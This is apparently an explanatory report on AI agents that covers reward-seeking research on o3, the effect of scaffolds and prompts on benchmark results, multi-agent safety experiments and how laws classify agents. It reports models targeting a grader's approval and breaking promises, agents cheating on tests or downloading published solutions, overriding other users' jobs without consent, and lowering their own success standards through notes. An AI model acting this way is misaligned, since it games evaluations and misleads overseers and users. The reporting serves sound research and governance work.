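A model can nevertheless learn to aim at the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows the developer's intentions, so reward-seeking is hard to detect.

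They separated the two by changing what the model believes. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. Both copies then attempted a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

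The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The documents that said the grader rewards honesty caused the change in the late version's behaviour, since it already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it received any documents.

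Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier but less reliable, because a model might not believe an odd claim about its grader or might recognise the set-up as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 took the contrast between users and grader for a test, so it submitted code in the style users preferred.

The researchers found the same trend in coding style, a much less serious matter. Across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly favoured the grader's preferences on matters such as whether to use double quotes, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, training it to cheat on tests increased the average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

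This is stronger evidence about mechanism than a fitted utility function, because the researchers changed a belief and observed the effect on the model's actions. Beliefs about the grader clearly affect what the late version of o3 does. But the model could behave the same way by following a simple rule of doing whatever graders like, without calculating expected reward. The definition also covers a model that seeks approval only to protect some other objective, such as by avoiding modification. Such a model might have a utility function, but that function would not be reward.

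*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The study was a course project on one model, and o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways for the result to identify the cause.

Training on varied tasks may be one cause of reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* models an agent's attempts at a task as either reasoning about reward or using a skill specific to the task. Both kinds can eventually earn full reward, both improve with practice, and practice on one task can help with others. In this model, reward-seeking becomes more likely as the number of different tasks grows, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. More variety is needed when reward-seeking is rarer at the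 start.

To see why variety might matter, suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they are all at one task, a habit specific to that task gets all the practice. If they are split evenly across 100 tasks, each specific habit gets only 100 attempts, while skill at working out what graders want can improve on every attempt. A commenter objected that the essay's model ignores the overhead of reasoning about reward, and that if such reasoning works only by drawing on the specific skill, training may do better to develop that skill directly.

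Arithmetic and careful reading are useful across tasks, so varied training should also favour many harmless strategies. The o3 results are consistent with the essay's hypothesis but don't test it, because they compare earlier and later points in one run rather than narrower and broader sets of tasks.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to allow quantitative tests of arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

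### The four parts of a learning agent

Training is also the most obvious sense in which a language model learns. A system can adapt in at least three other ways: within a single context, through memory files kept between sessions, and through weight updates after release. The table matches each process to Russell and Norvig's four parts of a learning agent.

| Process | Performance element | Critic | Learning element | Problem generator |
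|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training before release | The network | The grader or, in text prediction, the actual next token | The algorithm that adjusts the weights | Random variation between attempts; none if the text is fixed |
| Adaptation within one context | The network and the transcript | Test results or user comments, judged against the task | No separate part; the network responds to a longer text | Any experiments the agent tries |
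| Memory files between sessions | The network and the notes it reads | Test results, user comments or a review step | The step that writes and revises the notes | Any experiments the agent tries |
| Weight updates after release | The network | User ratings, task results or a grader | The algorithm that adjusts the weights | Random variation, or deliberate trials of new behaviour |

During reinforcement learning, the model and its training system together have all four parts of a learning agent. The released product often contains only the performance element. If its weights are frozen and nothing carries over between conversations, the thousandth user gets the same system as the first. Having learned during training does not make such a product a learning agent, just as the controller with the stored table is not utility-based merely because an engineer used utilities to fill the table.

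Adaptation within one context is harder to classify. Suppose the prompt gives a heating rate of one degree per half hour, but the transcript shows only half a degree per half hour, so the model starts heating earlier. Researchers call this in-context learning. The textbook distinguishes keeping track of the current situation, as when a controller records an open window, from improving the way the agent chooses, as when it corrects its estimate of the heating rate. In a language model agent, both may be just extra text in the transcript.

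The agent function can't show whether an agent learns, because a function that never changes can still include "start earlier after several slow mornings". We can reasonably say that an agent has learned if feedback changes what it would do in the same situation later. By that standard, some agents learn within a context, but only for as long as the relevant text stays there. For example, the lesson may be lost when Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter version.

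Memory files can make such lessons last. If the heating agent starts at five o'clock on a windy Monday and the room reaches only 19 degrees, it might write a note to start at half past four in windy weather. If it follows the note on the next windy day, it has learned in the textbook sense, even though its weights have not changed. An agent that only stores the user's address in a file has memory but has not learned in this sense. The agents that Szeider left without a task also kept notes, but they had no outside standard that a critic could use to judge their results.

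An agent that writes its own notes could change the standard it is judged by, a problem Russell and Norvig anticipated when they put the performance standard outside the agent. For example, the heating agent could write that the occupants don't mind 18 degrees. If later sessions treat that note as the target, the agent has lowered its own standard for success.

A model's weights can change after release in two ways. A developer may collect user ratings, train a new version and release it months later. In that case the learning agent includes the developer's staff and training system, and the product stays fixed between versions. Software may instead update the weights automatically while the product is in use, which makes the product itself a learning agent. The difference matters for any law with special rules for systems that keep learning after release.

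### Whether language model agents belong in the learning class

Popular guides often class language model agents as learning agents regardless of how they are set up. *Types of AI agents*, Stryker's guide on IBM's website, describes a range from simple rule-based systems to advanced learning systems, powered by language models, that "adapt and improve over time". The guide lists the same four parts of a learning agent as the textbook. An agent that revises its notes after seeing its results can meet that definition, but a customer-service agent with frozen weights and no memory between conversations does not, because it can't use earlier conversations to improve later ones.

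Another page, IBM's *What is a goal-based agent?*, ranks agents in five levels of complexity and places learning agents above goal-based agents. In Russell and Norvig's scheme, any type of agent can also be a learning agent. A thermostat that raises its threshold after complaints is both a simple reflex agent and a learning agent. A programming agent that can plan and carry out a day's work but keeps nothing afterwards may learn only within each session. A regulator who used IBM's hierarchy to set levels of oversight could supervise the thermostat more closely than the programming agent.

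## How much do the prompt and scaffold change what the same model does?

Changing the prompt or scaffold can move a model's test score by between almost nothing and about 20 percentage points, and in some experiments it changes how safely the agent behaves by much more. Changing the model usually affects scores more than changing the prompt or scaffold if the models differ widely in ability, but the scaffold can matter as much or more if they are close.

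### One model in several scaffolds

Running one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks directly measures the scaffold's effect. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), which proposes a common format for recording test results, includes a small example from a set of agent tasks called CocoaBench. GPT-5.4 scored 45.1% in both Codex and a scaffold called OpenClaw, but 36.6% in a third called Cocoa Agent, which also cost about three times as much per task as Codex. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw lowered the score to 34.0%, a drop of 11.1 points, compared with 8.5 points when GPT-5.4 was moved from OpenClaw to Cocoa Agent.

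In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. On tasks that involved reproducing the results of research papers, a scaffold with prompts written for that work beat a general-purpose scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons. On fixing software bugs, a scaffold with its own code-editing commands beat the general-purpose one in 11 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of these 24 comparisons. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI models in another.

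On the leaderboard's browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, with accuracy only two points apart. These systems differ in both model and scaffold, so the comparison can't show which caused the extra cost. The leaderboard also includes only two scaffolds per benchmark, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

Most scaffold comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold once, although an agent rarely gets the same score twice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured this variation by rerunning unchanged systems. It tested seven models in three widely used scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on real software bugs. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set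 of 445 tasks, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by only 0.2 points, although mini-SWE-agent gives the model just one tool, a command line.

Some pairings of model and scaffold did show large effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it does not continue responses that hit the output limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

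All three scaffolds are mature products, so these results are weak evidence about badly built ones. Liu and Han cite an earlier comparison in which the same model and scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

### Changing the scaffold or changing the model

In Liu and Han's tests, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was far larger than any scaffold effect. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every scaffold, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15.

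When models are more similar in ability, changing the scaffold affects results about as much as changing the model. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models from 2025 in three scaffolds on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The table gives the percentage of tasks each combination passed.

| Model | MiniSWE | OpenHands | Terminus2 |
|---|---|---|---|
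| GPT-5 | 34 | 45 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| Devstral 2 | 36 | 31 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 35 | 43 |
| Kimi K2 | 33 | 31 | 33 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 29 | 31 | 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 30 | 40 |

In the table, two scaffolds with the same model differ by 6.4 points on average, and two models in the same scaffold differ by 6.0. Each model-scaffold pair attempted each task once, and a pass rate of 35% on 89 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance could explain much of both averages. Chance is less likely to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's 21-point range.

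Larger studies disagree about whether the model or the scaffold matters more. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in its developer's own scaffold and in Terminus-2. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the range of model effects on scores was 5.2 times as wide as the range of scaffold effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that the variance in scores on long coding tasks was 7.8 times as large between scaffolds as between models.

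The choice of models probably explains most of this disagreement. Shi and colleagues included both GPT-5 nano, a small, cheap model, and Claude Opus 4.6. In the other study, changing the model within one scaffold never moved the score by more than 5 points, so those models performed similarly. The relative size of the two effects depends on how different the models are and how different the scaffolds are, so there is no general ratio between them.

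An average can also hide effects that point in opposite directions. *MedicalHarness* (2026) handles this by splitting the variation in scores into parts for the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them and repeated runs. The share that involves the scaffold is

(SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T

where SS_H is the sum of squares for the scaffold's average effect, SS_MH is the sum for the interaction and SS_T is the total. Suppose model A scores 60 in one scaffold and 50 in another, while model B scores 40 and 50, and reruns give identical results. Both scaffolds average 50, so SS_H is zero. But the first scaffold helps A and hurts B, and the interaction accounts for 100 of the total of 200. The scaffold is therefore involved in half of the variation, even though neither scaffold is better on average.

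Stronger models might depend less on their scaffolds, but the evidence is mixed. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73). This pattern did not hold on a stricter measure that counted only full credit, where the correlation was +0.16.

Public rankings often mix the effect of the model with the effect of the scaffold. *TerminalWorld* (2026) lists official Terminal-Bench scores of 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but DeepSeek's score came from its own scaffold. When both models ran in Terminus-2 on the TerminalWorld tasks, Claude scored 62.5% and DeepSeek scored 50.0%. The tasks and reasoning settings also changed, so the wider gap doesn't measure the scaffold's effect. Still, the official scores alone don't show that the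 two models are about equally good.

### What differs inside the scaffolds

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents on 12 dimensions to find out what their scaffolds contain. Rombaut examined a single version of each agent, traced its main loop and recorded how it handled matters such as tools, memory and long conversations. He tied each claim to a file and line of code. He did the analysis alone, using language models to help navigate the code and checking their observations against it. He did not test performance, so the comparison cannot show which designs work better.

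The 13 agents differ widely in who or what decides the next step. In Aider, the user chooses which files to work on and the model has no tools to call. Agentless follows a fixed series of steps. Seven agents use a simple loop like the one in Codex. Moatless Tools has up to 37 kinds of action and can run a tree search, which tries several sequences of actions and compares them. Eleven agents combine more than one of these patterns.

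All 13 agents in the study count as "tool-using, memory-augmented, planning" agents under the broad categories of earlier surveys. This includes Aider, whose model cannot call a tool, and five agents that keep nothing between sessions. A governance scheme that used those three labels to set tiers would put all 13 in the same tier.

The textbook types can make finer distinctions, but a single setting can change which type an agent fits. Moatless Tools can run the same model, with the same code for each step, in either a simple loop or a tree search. In the simple loop, the type depends on how the network picks its next action, as it did for the heating agent with tools. In the tree search, the scaffold scores the results of actions from −100 to 100, passes the scores back to earlier steps and uses them to decide which branch to explore. This is close to a utility-based agent because the program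 explicitly compares outcomes by their scores.

Safety controls varied just as much. Codex has a sandbox and a second model that scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocks calls above 80. Aider relies on the user to review each change. Neither the broad labels nor the textbook types reflect this difference.

### The same model alone and in a team

A scaffold can also connect several copies of a model into a team, which may change the agents' behavior as well as their skill. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked five Claude models to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

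No program could meet both the safety and the savings goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treatment cost $4,000 while discharge cost $500. Even a program that treated 27 of the 28 patients with sepsis and no one else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Each model worked either alone or as a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, than for the same model alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, which involved a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's capability nor its results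 on one task predicted how its teams would behave on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent does its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix harms they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points.

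This explanation has some weaknesses. The language model that labelled these behaviours had access to each run's outcome, so it may have been more likely to find neglect in runs that went badly, although its instructions required quotations as evidence. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Telling the manager to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to edit any file, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points over the ordinary team. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the gain was 32 points, which brought the teams close to a single agent whose system prompt included two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. The model, the number of agents and the basic tools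 stayed the same, so changing the written responsibilities was enough to change the team's choices.

### When each agent serves a different user

The agents in those teams shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different users but draw on the same resource. In one of their four simulations, agents serving different researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30%.

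Agents running on different models still behaved very differently within the same set-up. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. A Claude model judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones.

Adding an agent to direct the others improved results in the budget simulation, but a lead agent made little difference in another simulation, where groups of agents placed shared orders or bookings. The test there was whether the result respected one user's specific request. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases that Opus 5 teams had failed, and the teams succeeded 45.5% of the time when they simply tried again and 47.4% when only a lead agent could check out.

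Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%. Without the block, an agent could complete the order before the software had shown it another agent's message. Some of the apparent disregard for other users was therefore a message delivery problem, which a different model might not have fixed.

### Changing only the instructions

A third simulation comes closest to a controlled test of the prompt. Agents had to find appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving a routine appointment and rebooking the displaced patient. Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent three extra instructions: do not offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, act on relevant information even if it comes from another caller, and book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for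 Sonnet 5.

Before the change, Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, and Sonnet 5 agents often suggested a waiting list or self-care. The new instructions specified which outcome to prefer and nearly stated what the test rewarded, so the result does not mean that more detailed instructions generally make agents better.

Other prompt changes have much smaller effects. Rombaut cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which prompts that encouraged or discouraged writing tests changed coding agents' success rates by at most 2.6 points. The difference may arise because a capable model gains little from advice on a familiar task, but cannot know which of two acceptable outcomes its operator prefers unless told. This would also fit the share-trading experiment by Menon and colleagues, where editing the stated goal immediately redirected some models'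 investments.

### What to record, and when to classify again

A tier based on a model's name or a broad design label can become wrong when someone edits the prompt or adds another agent. An organisation would need a fuller record of the system to notice such changes. The table lists suggested items to record and changes that should lead to reclassification.

| What to record | When to classify again |
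|---|---|
| Exact version of every model the scaffold calls | A model is replaced or updated |
| System prompt and each agent's role | An edit changes goals, priorities or responsibilities |
| Scaffold version and loop settings | A setting adds search or lets the model choose its own steps |
| Tools, access and approval steps | The agent gains a new kind of action or loses an approval step |
| Memory and instructions the agent writes for itself | The agent starts carrying instructions between sessions |
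| Other agents and how messages reach them | One agent becomes a team or starts meeting other users' agents |

Access should have its own entry because it can change how an agent completes a task. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution to the bug they were supposed to fix in 71% of their attempts. A software update can change the approval steps because, as Reid and colleagues note, the software that runs the loop may also control when the agent has to ask a person.

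Some of these details are hard to record because they change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same access point. Codex rebuilds its list of tools for every call to the model, and the model can request wider access during a session. The record for such a system should cover the widest access the agent could obtain, because a list made at one moment may be out of date by the next call. In Cline and Gemini CLI, the model can write instructions that the scaffold loads into later sessions, so the prompt can change without a new release from the developer.

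Classifying a system again after every update would be impractical. Liu and Han report that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day, and that in one earlier study 35 consecutive releases of a scaffold brought no significant improvement in scores. It would be more manageable to keep a fixed set of tests, run them several times on the unchanged system to see how much its results vary, and look more closely when an update moves the results outside that range. The tests should record how the system behaves as well as whether it succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues point out that on web benchmarks, an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero.

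Small test sets will miss many changes. Liu and Han estimate that 45 tasks reveal a 12-point difference between scaffolds only about half the time, while 445 tasks reveal a 5-point difference four times out of five. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If an update introduced a dangerous action in one run out of 1,000, testers would have only a 36% chance of seeing it even once in 445 runs. New tools, weaker approval steps or new connections to other agents should therefore trigger reclassification even if the test results stay the same.

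## Do laws and official frameworks use the textbook types?

The textbook types appear in introductory reports and vendors' guides, but the EU AI Act, California's law on frontier models and Singapore's framework for agentic AI attach no duties to them. Their provisions depend instead on what a system is for, how much computing power was used to train its model, or what the system can access and do. However, one textbook distinction, between systems that stay fixed after release and those that keep learning, does have legal consequences.

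### From types to profiles at the World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2024), a primer written with the consulting firm Capgemini, presents the types but doesn't base any safeguards on them. It defines simple reflex, model-based reflex, goal-based and utility-based agents, with examples ranging from keyword spam filters to self-driving systems. Like Russell and Norvig, it treats learning as a component rather than a fifth type. It attributes potential harm largely to the context where an agent works, so the same agent might pose little risk in customer service but a serious one in healthcare.

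The primer fits language model agents into the types only loosely. Its summary describes agents with memory, planning and tools as utility-based, although an agent can have all three without calculating a utility. The summary also describes a learning component that improves the agent as the model gathers more input, but an agent with frozen weights and no memory between sessions does not improve this way.

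An article by the World Economic Forum (2025) still listed the textbook types in May 2025. That November, the Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025) instead classified agents on seven dimensions: function, breadth of role, predictability, autonomy (how far the agent decides when and how to act towards a goal), authority (what it may access and do), use case and environment. A robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy and low authority, because it finds its own way around a home but can only sense, move and clean. A personal assistant needs more oversight, especially if its owner lets it send messages instead of only drafting them.

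The World Economic Forum's report treats autonomy and authority as design choices, so an organisation can reduce either without replacing the agent. Under its framework, every agent gets a baseline of access limits, testing and logging, and further safeguards depend on the agent's profile. The report gives no rule for combining the profile's dimensions into a level, so two organisations could describe an agent identically and still supervise it differently.

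This scheme keeps part of Russell and Norvig's chapter, its way of classifying environments. The Forum calls an environment simple if the agent has complete information, outcomes are predictable, conditions do not change, episodes are independent and no other agents matter. These criteria are close to those in *Intelligent Agents*. The chapter's account of environments has probably lasted better than its account of programs because a deployer can examine an agent's surroundings without knowing how the model chooses its actions.

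Predictability is a less reliable dimension. The Forum calls an agent deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Software can make a language model largely repeatable by always selecting the most probable token, but repeatability alone does not let anyone predict how the model will respond to a prompt they have not tried.

The third report in the series, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), is a playbook for authorising each deployment separately. It proposes a written record of what the agent may do, what it may do only under certain conditions, what it may never do, and who is accountable. An agent that works in two workflows needs two records because, according to the report, the same agent can present different risks depending on its tools, its memory and the software that directs its steps. This is consistent with the scaffold experiments.

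### A vendor's case for oversight by type

Tanium, which sells software for managing an organisation's computers, does base oversight on the textbook types. Its guide *Types of AI agents* recommends low oversight for simple reflex agents, low to medium for model-based agents, medium for goal-based agents, medium to high for utility-based agents and high for learning agents. Tanium's reasoning is that people can easily trace a fixed rule, while planning, trade-offs and learning each make an agent's behaviour harder to predict.

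The heating controllers are a counterexample to Tanium's ranking. The utility-based controller and its lookup-table copy behave identically, so they are equally predictable and can do equal damage, but the ranking would give the first medium to high oversight and the second low oversight. The ranking also omits what the agent controls. If a faulty sensor makes a one-line rule turn off a hospital's heating, the wards will go cold, even though engineers can easily find the cause afterwards.

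The guide is more convincing as advice on what to inspect. It suggests checking the rules of a reflex agent, the stored state of a model-based agent, the permitted routes of a goal-based agent, the weights in a utility function, and any drift in a learning agent. This works when those parts exist separately. In a language model agent, the rules and any utilities may be spread through the network, where an auditor cannot read them directly. The controls Tanium lists for its own product include role-based access, human approval and gradual rollouts, which would all suit any type of agent.

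### Autonomy in the textbook and in governance

Some academic writing on governance draws on a different part of the textbook, its account of autonomy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and reported that many rely on this account. It names only three examples, which is thin evidence for "many". One of them, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025), takes its list of an agent's traits from Russell and Norvig but its definition of autonomy from Müller, who defines it as acting without guidance from others. The review also excluded 33 works that were not peer-reviewed, so it is a better guide to academic papers than to official documents.

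According to *Intelligent Agents*, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. The chapter illustrates this with a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear has more autonomy than one that does not. Russell and Norvig value autonomy because it lets an agent make up for mistaken or incomplete built-in knowledge. They accept that a new agent needs some built-in knowledge, since it would otherwise have to act at random.

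A pretrained language model is hard to place on this scale. Its weights hold much knowledge before the agent receives its first percept, but no designer wrote most of that knowledge or could list it. The agent starts with a lot of autonomy if pretraining counts as its own learning, but an agent that answers from its weights has very little if pretraining counts as built-in knowledge. Counting it as built-in knowledge fits the chapter better, because Russell and Norvig treat the beetle's instincts as built in although they came from evolution rather than a person, and pretraining likewise ends before the individual agent starts work.

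On that reading, the best test is a case where the agent's training conflicts with what it observes. Suppose a programming agent calls a library function whose name changed after the model's training ended. An agent that reads the error message, looks up the new name and uses it is relying on its percepts, while one that repeats the old call is behaving like the beetle. This kind of autonomy belongs to the running system and not to the model alone, because the same weights could produce either result, depending on whether the scaffold returns the error message and lets the model search the documentation.

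The textbook definition of autonomy is also a poor guide to oversight, because writers on governance usually use the word to mean acting without human direction, as the Forum's reports and Müller's account do. A program that pays invoices by fixed rules, without human approval, has little autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense but a lot in the governance sense. An agent that learns from every invoice but waits for approval before each payment has a lot in Russell and Norvig's sense but little in the governance sense. A regulator who copied the textbook definition into a rule could end up supervising the second agent more closely than the first.

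### Bent's redefinition of "agent"

Bent argues that the word "agent" has become too vague to be useful. Two papers at the same conference used it in their titles, one for language models that make medical decisions as a group and the other for programs that learn games such as hide-and-seek by trial and error. A test built for one kind of system may not suit the other. Bent also warns that policymakers could write rules using obsolete or incomplete definitions.

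Bent's alternative requires an agent, at minimum, to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning over several steps, and keep a representation of its environment that persists between interactions. Systems that qualify receive one of three levels on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, consistency over time, learning, and autonomy. A standard robot vacuum cleaner is at the lowest level for interaction and goals but at the middle level for autonomy, because it works alone and returns to its charger when its battery runs low.

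These requirements exclude purely reactive systems and systems without memory, so Russell and Norvig's simple reflex agent would not count as an agent. This narrower definition might help researchers compare similar systems, but it would be dangerous in a law. A reactive program that can close a gas valve would fall outside the law however much harm it could do. The planning requirement would also be hard to check, as Arghal and colleagues' grid experiments showed.

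Bent recognises part of this difficulty. Two systems with similar architectures can fall on different sides of the line because of details in how developers built and deployed them, so Bent advises evaluating what a system can do instead of relying on architecture alone. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that "AI agent" still lacks a standard definition and matches the five dimensions to existing tests. One test of tool use adds a point each time an agent makes the best use of a tool, and subtracts a point for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool. A regulator could use a measure like this without first defining "agent".

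### What the EU AI Act depends on

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, comes closest to a textbook distinction in its definition of an AI system. Such a system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A heating controller that only follows a rule written by a programmer is therefore outside the Act.

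This boundary doesn't match the divisions between the textbook types. A simple reflex agent that learned its rules from data could fall inside it. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines list a chess program that uses a classical search method as an example of software outside it, whereas the Forum's primer uses a chess engine as an example of a goal-based agent.

If a system meets the definition, whether the most extensive duties apply depends mainly on its intended purpose. The Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, scoring people's credit and serving as a safety component in the supply of heating. A language model agent that runs the heater in one flat would not be high-risk, but the same agent could be if it were a safety component of a city's heating network. The Act exempts some listed systems, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task,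 unless they profile people.

The provider states the intended purpose in its instructions and marketing, which is awkward for a general assistant that people can use for almost anything. A company that edits an assistant's prompt to make it rank job applicants may have changed the intended purpose and taken on the provider's duties. Raji and Bashir also cite a legal paper by Saloustrou, who doubts that the Act can deal well with agents that make decisions beyond predefined limits.

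Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) by the number of training tokens and then by six. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

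6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

so the model is just over the threshold. Its provider must test it, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII such as the model's size, training data, types of input and output, number of users and evaluation results. The criterion on evaluations mentions the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, so properties associated with agents can count towards a designation. But the designation applies to the model, so the four heating set-ups that shared one set of weights would all contain a model with the same status, despite their different memory, tools and planning.

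### Rules in California, Singapore and China

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, also starts from training compute, but with a threshold ten times as high, at 10^26 operations. The model in the example above would fall well short. Some of the main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company that only writes a prompt and scaffold for someone else's model is not a frontier developer under this law, no matter how much power it gives the agent.

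SB 53 covers model behaviour through its incident reporting rules. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The duty to report depends on what the model did, regardless of what type of program it is.

Singapore launched its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Raji and Bashir call it the world's first governance model specifically for agentic AI. The framework describes agentic systems as able to plan over several steps towards an objective, which resembles the goal-based type, but it acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is. Its recommendations do not require an organisation to prove that a program plans in the textbook sense.

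Under the framework, organisations should limit risks in advance, make people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. They should consider factors such as whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Raji and Bashir note that the framework lists kinds of harm, such as unauthorised actions and data breaches, but does not sort systems into risk classes as the EU does.

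China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public. Providers must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A simple chatbot with a large audience could therefore face duties that a sophisticated agent used only within one company would not.

### Systems that keep learning

Lawmakers focus on a narrower problem than the textbook covers, which is that a system may change after someone has checked it. A model that stays fixed after training does not have this problem.

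Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. Suppose an agent running a heating network gives one building too little heat. The residents buy electric heaters, which raise the temperature readings, and the agent learns from those readings to supply even less heat.

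Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The provider of the heating agent might specify that the agent will revise its estimate of each building's heating rate every night, within stated limits, and those revisions would not require a new assessment. If the agent started to ration heat according to residents' payment records, the provider could not rely on this exception.

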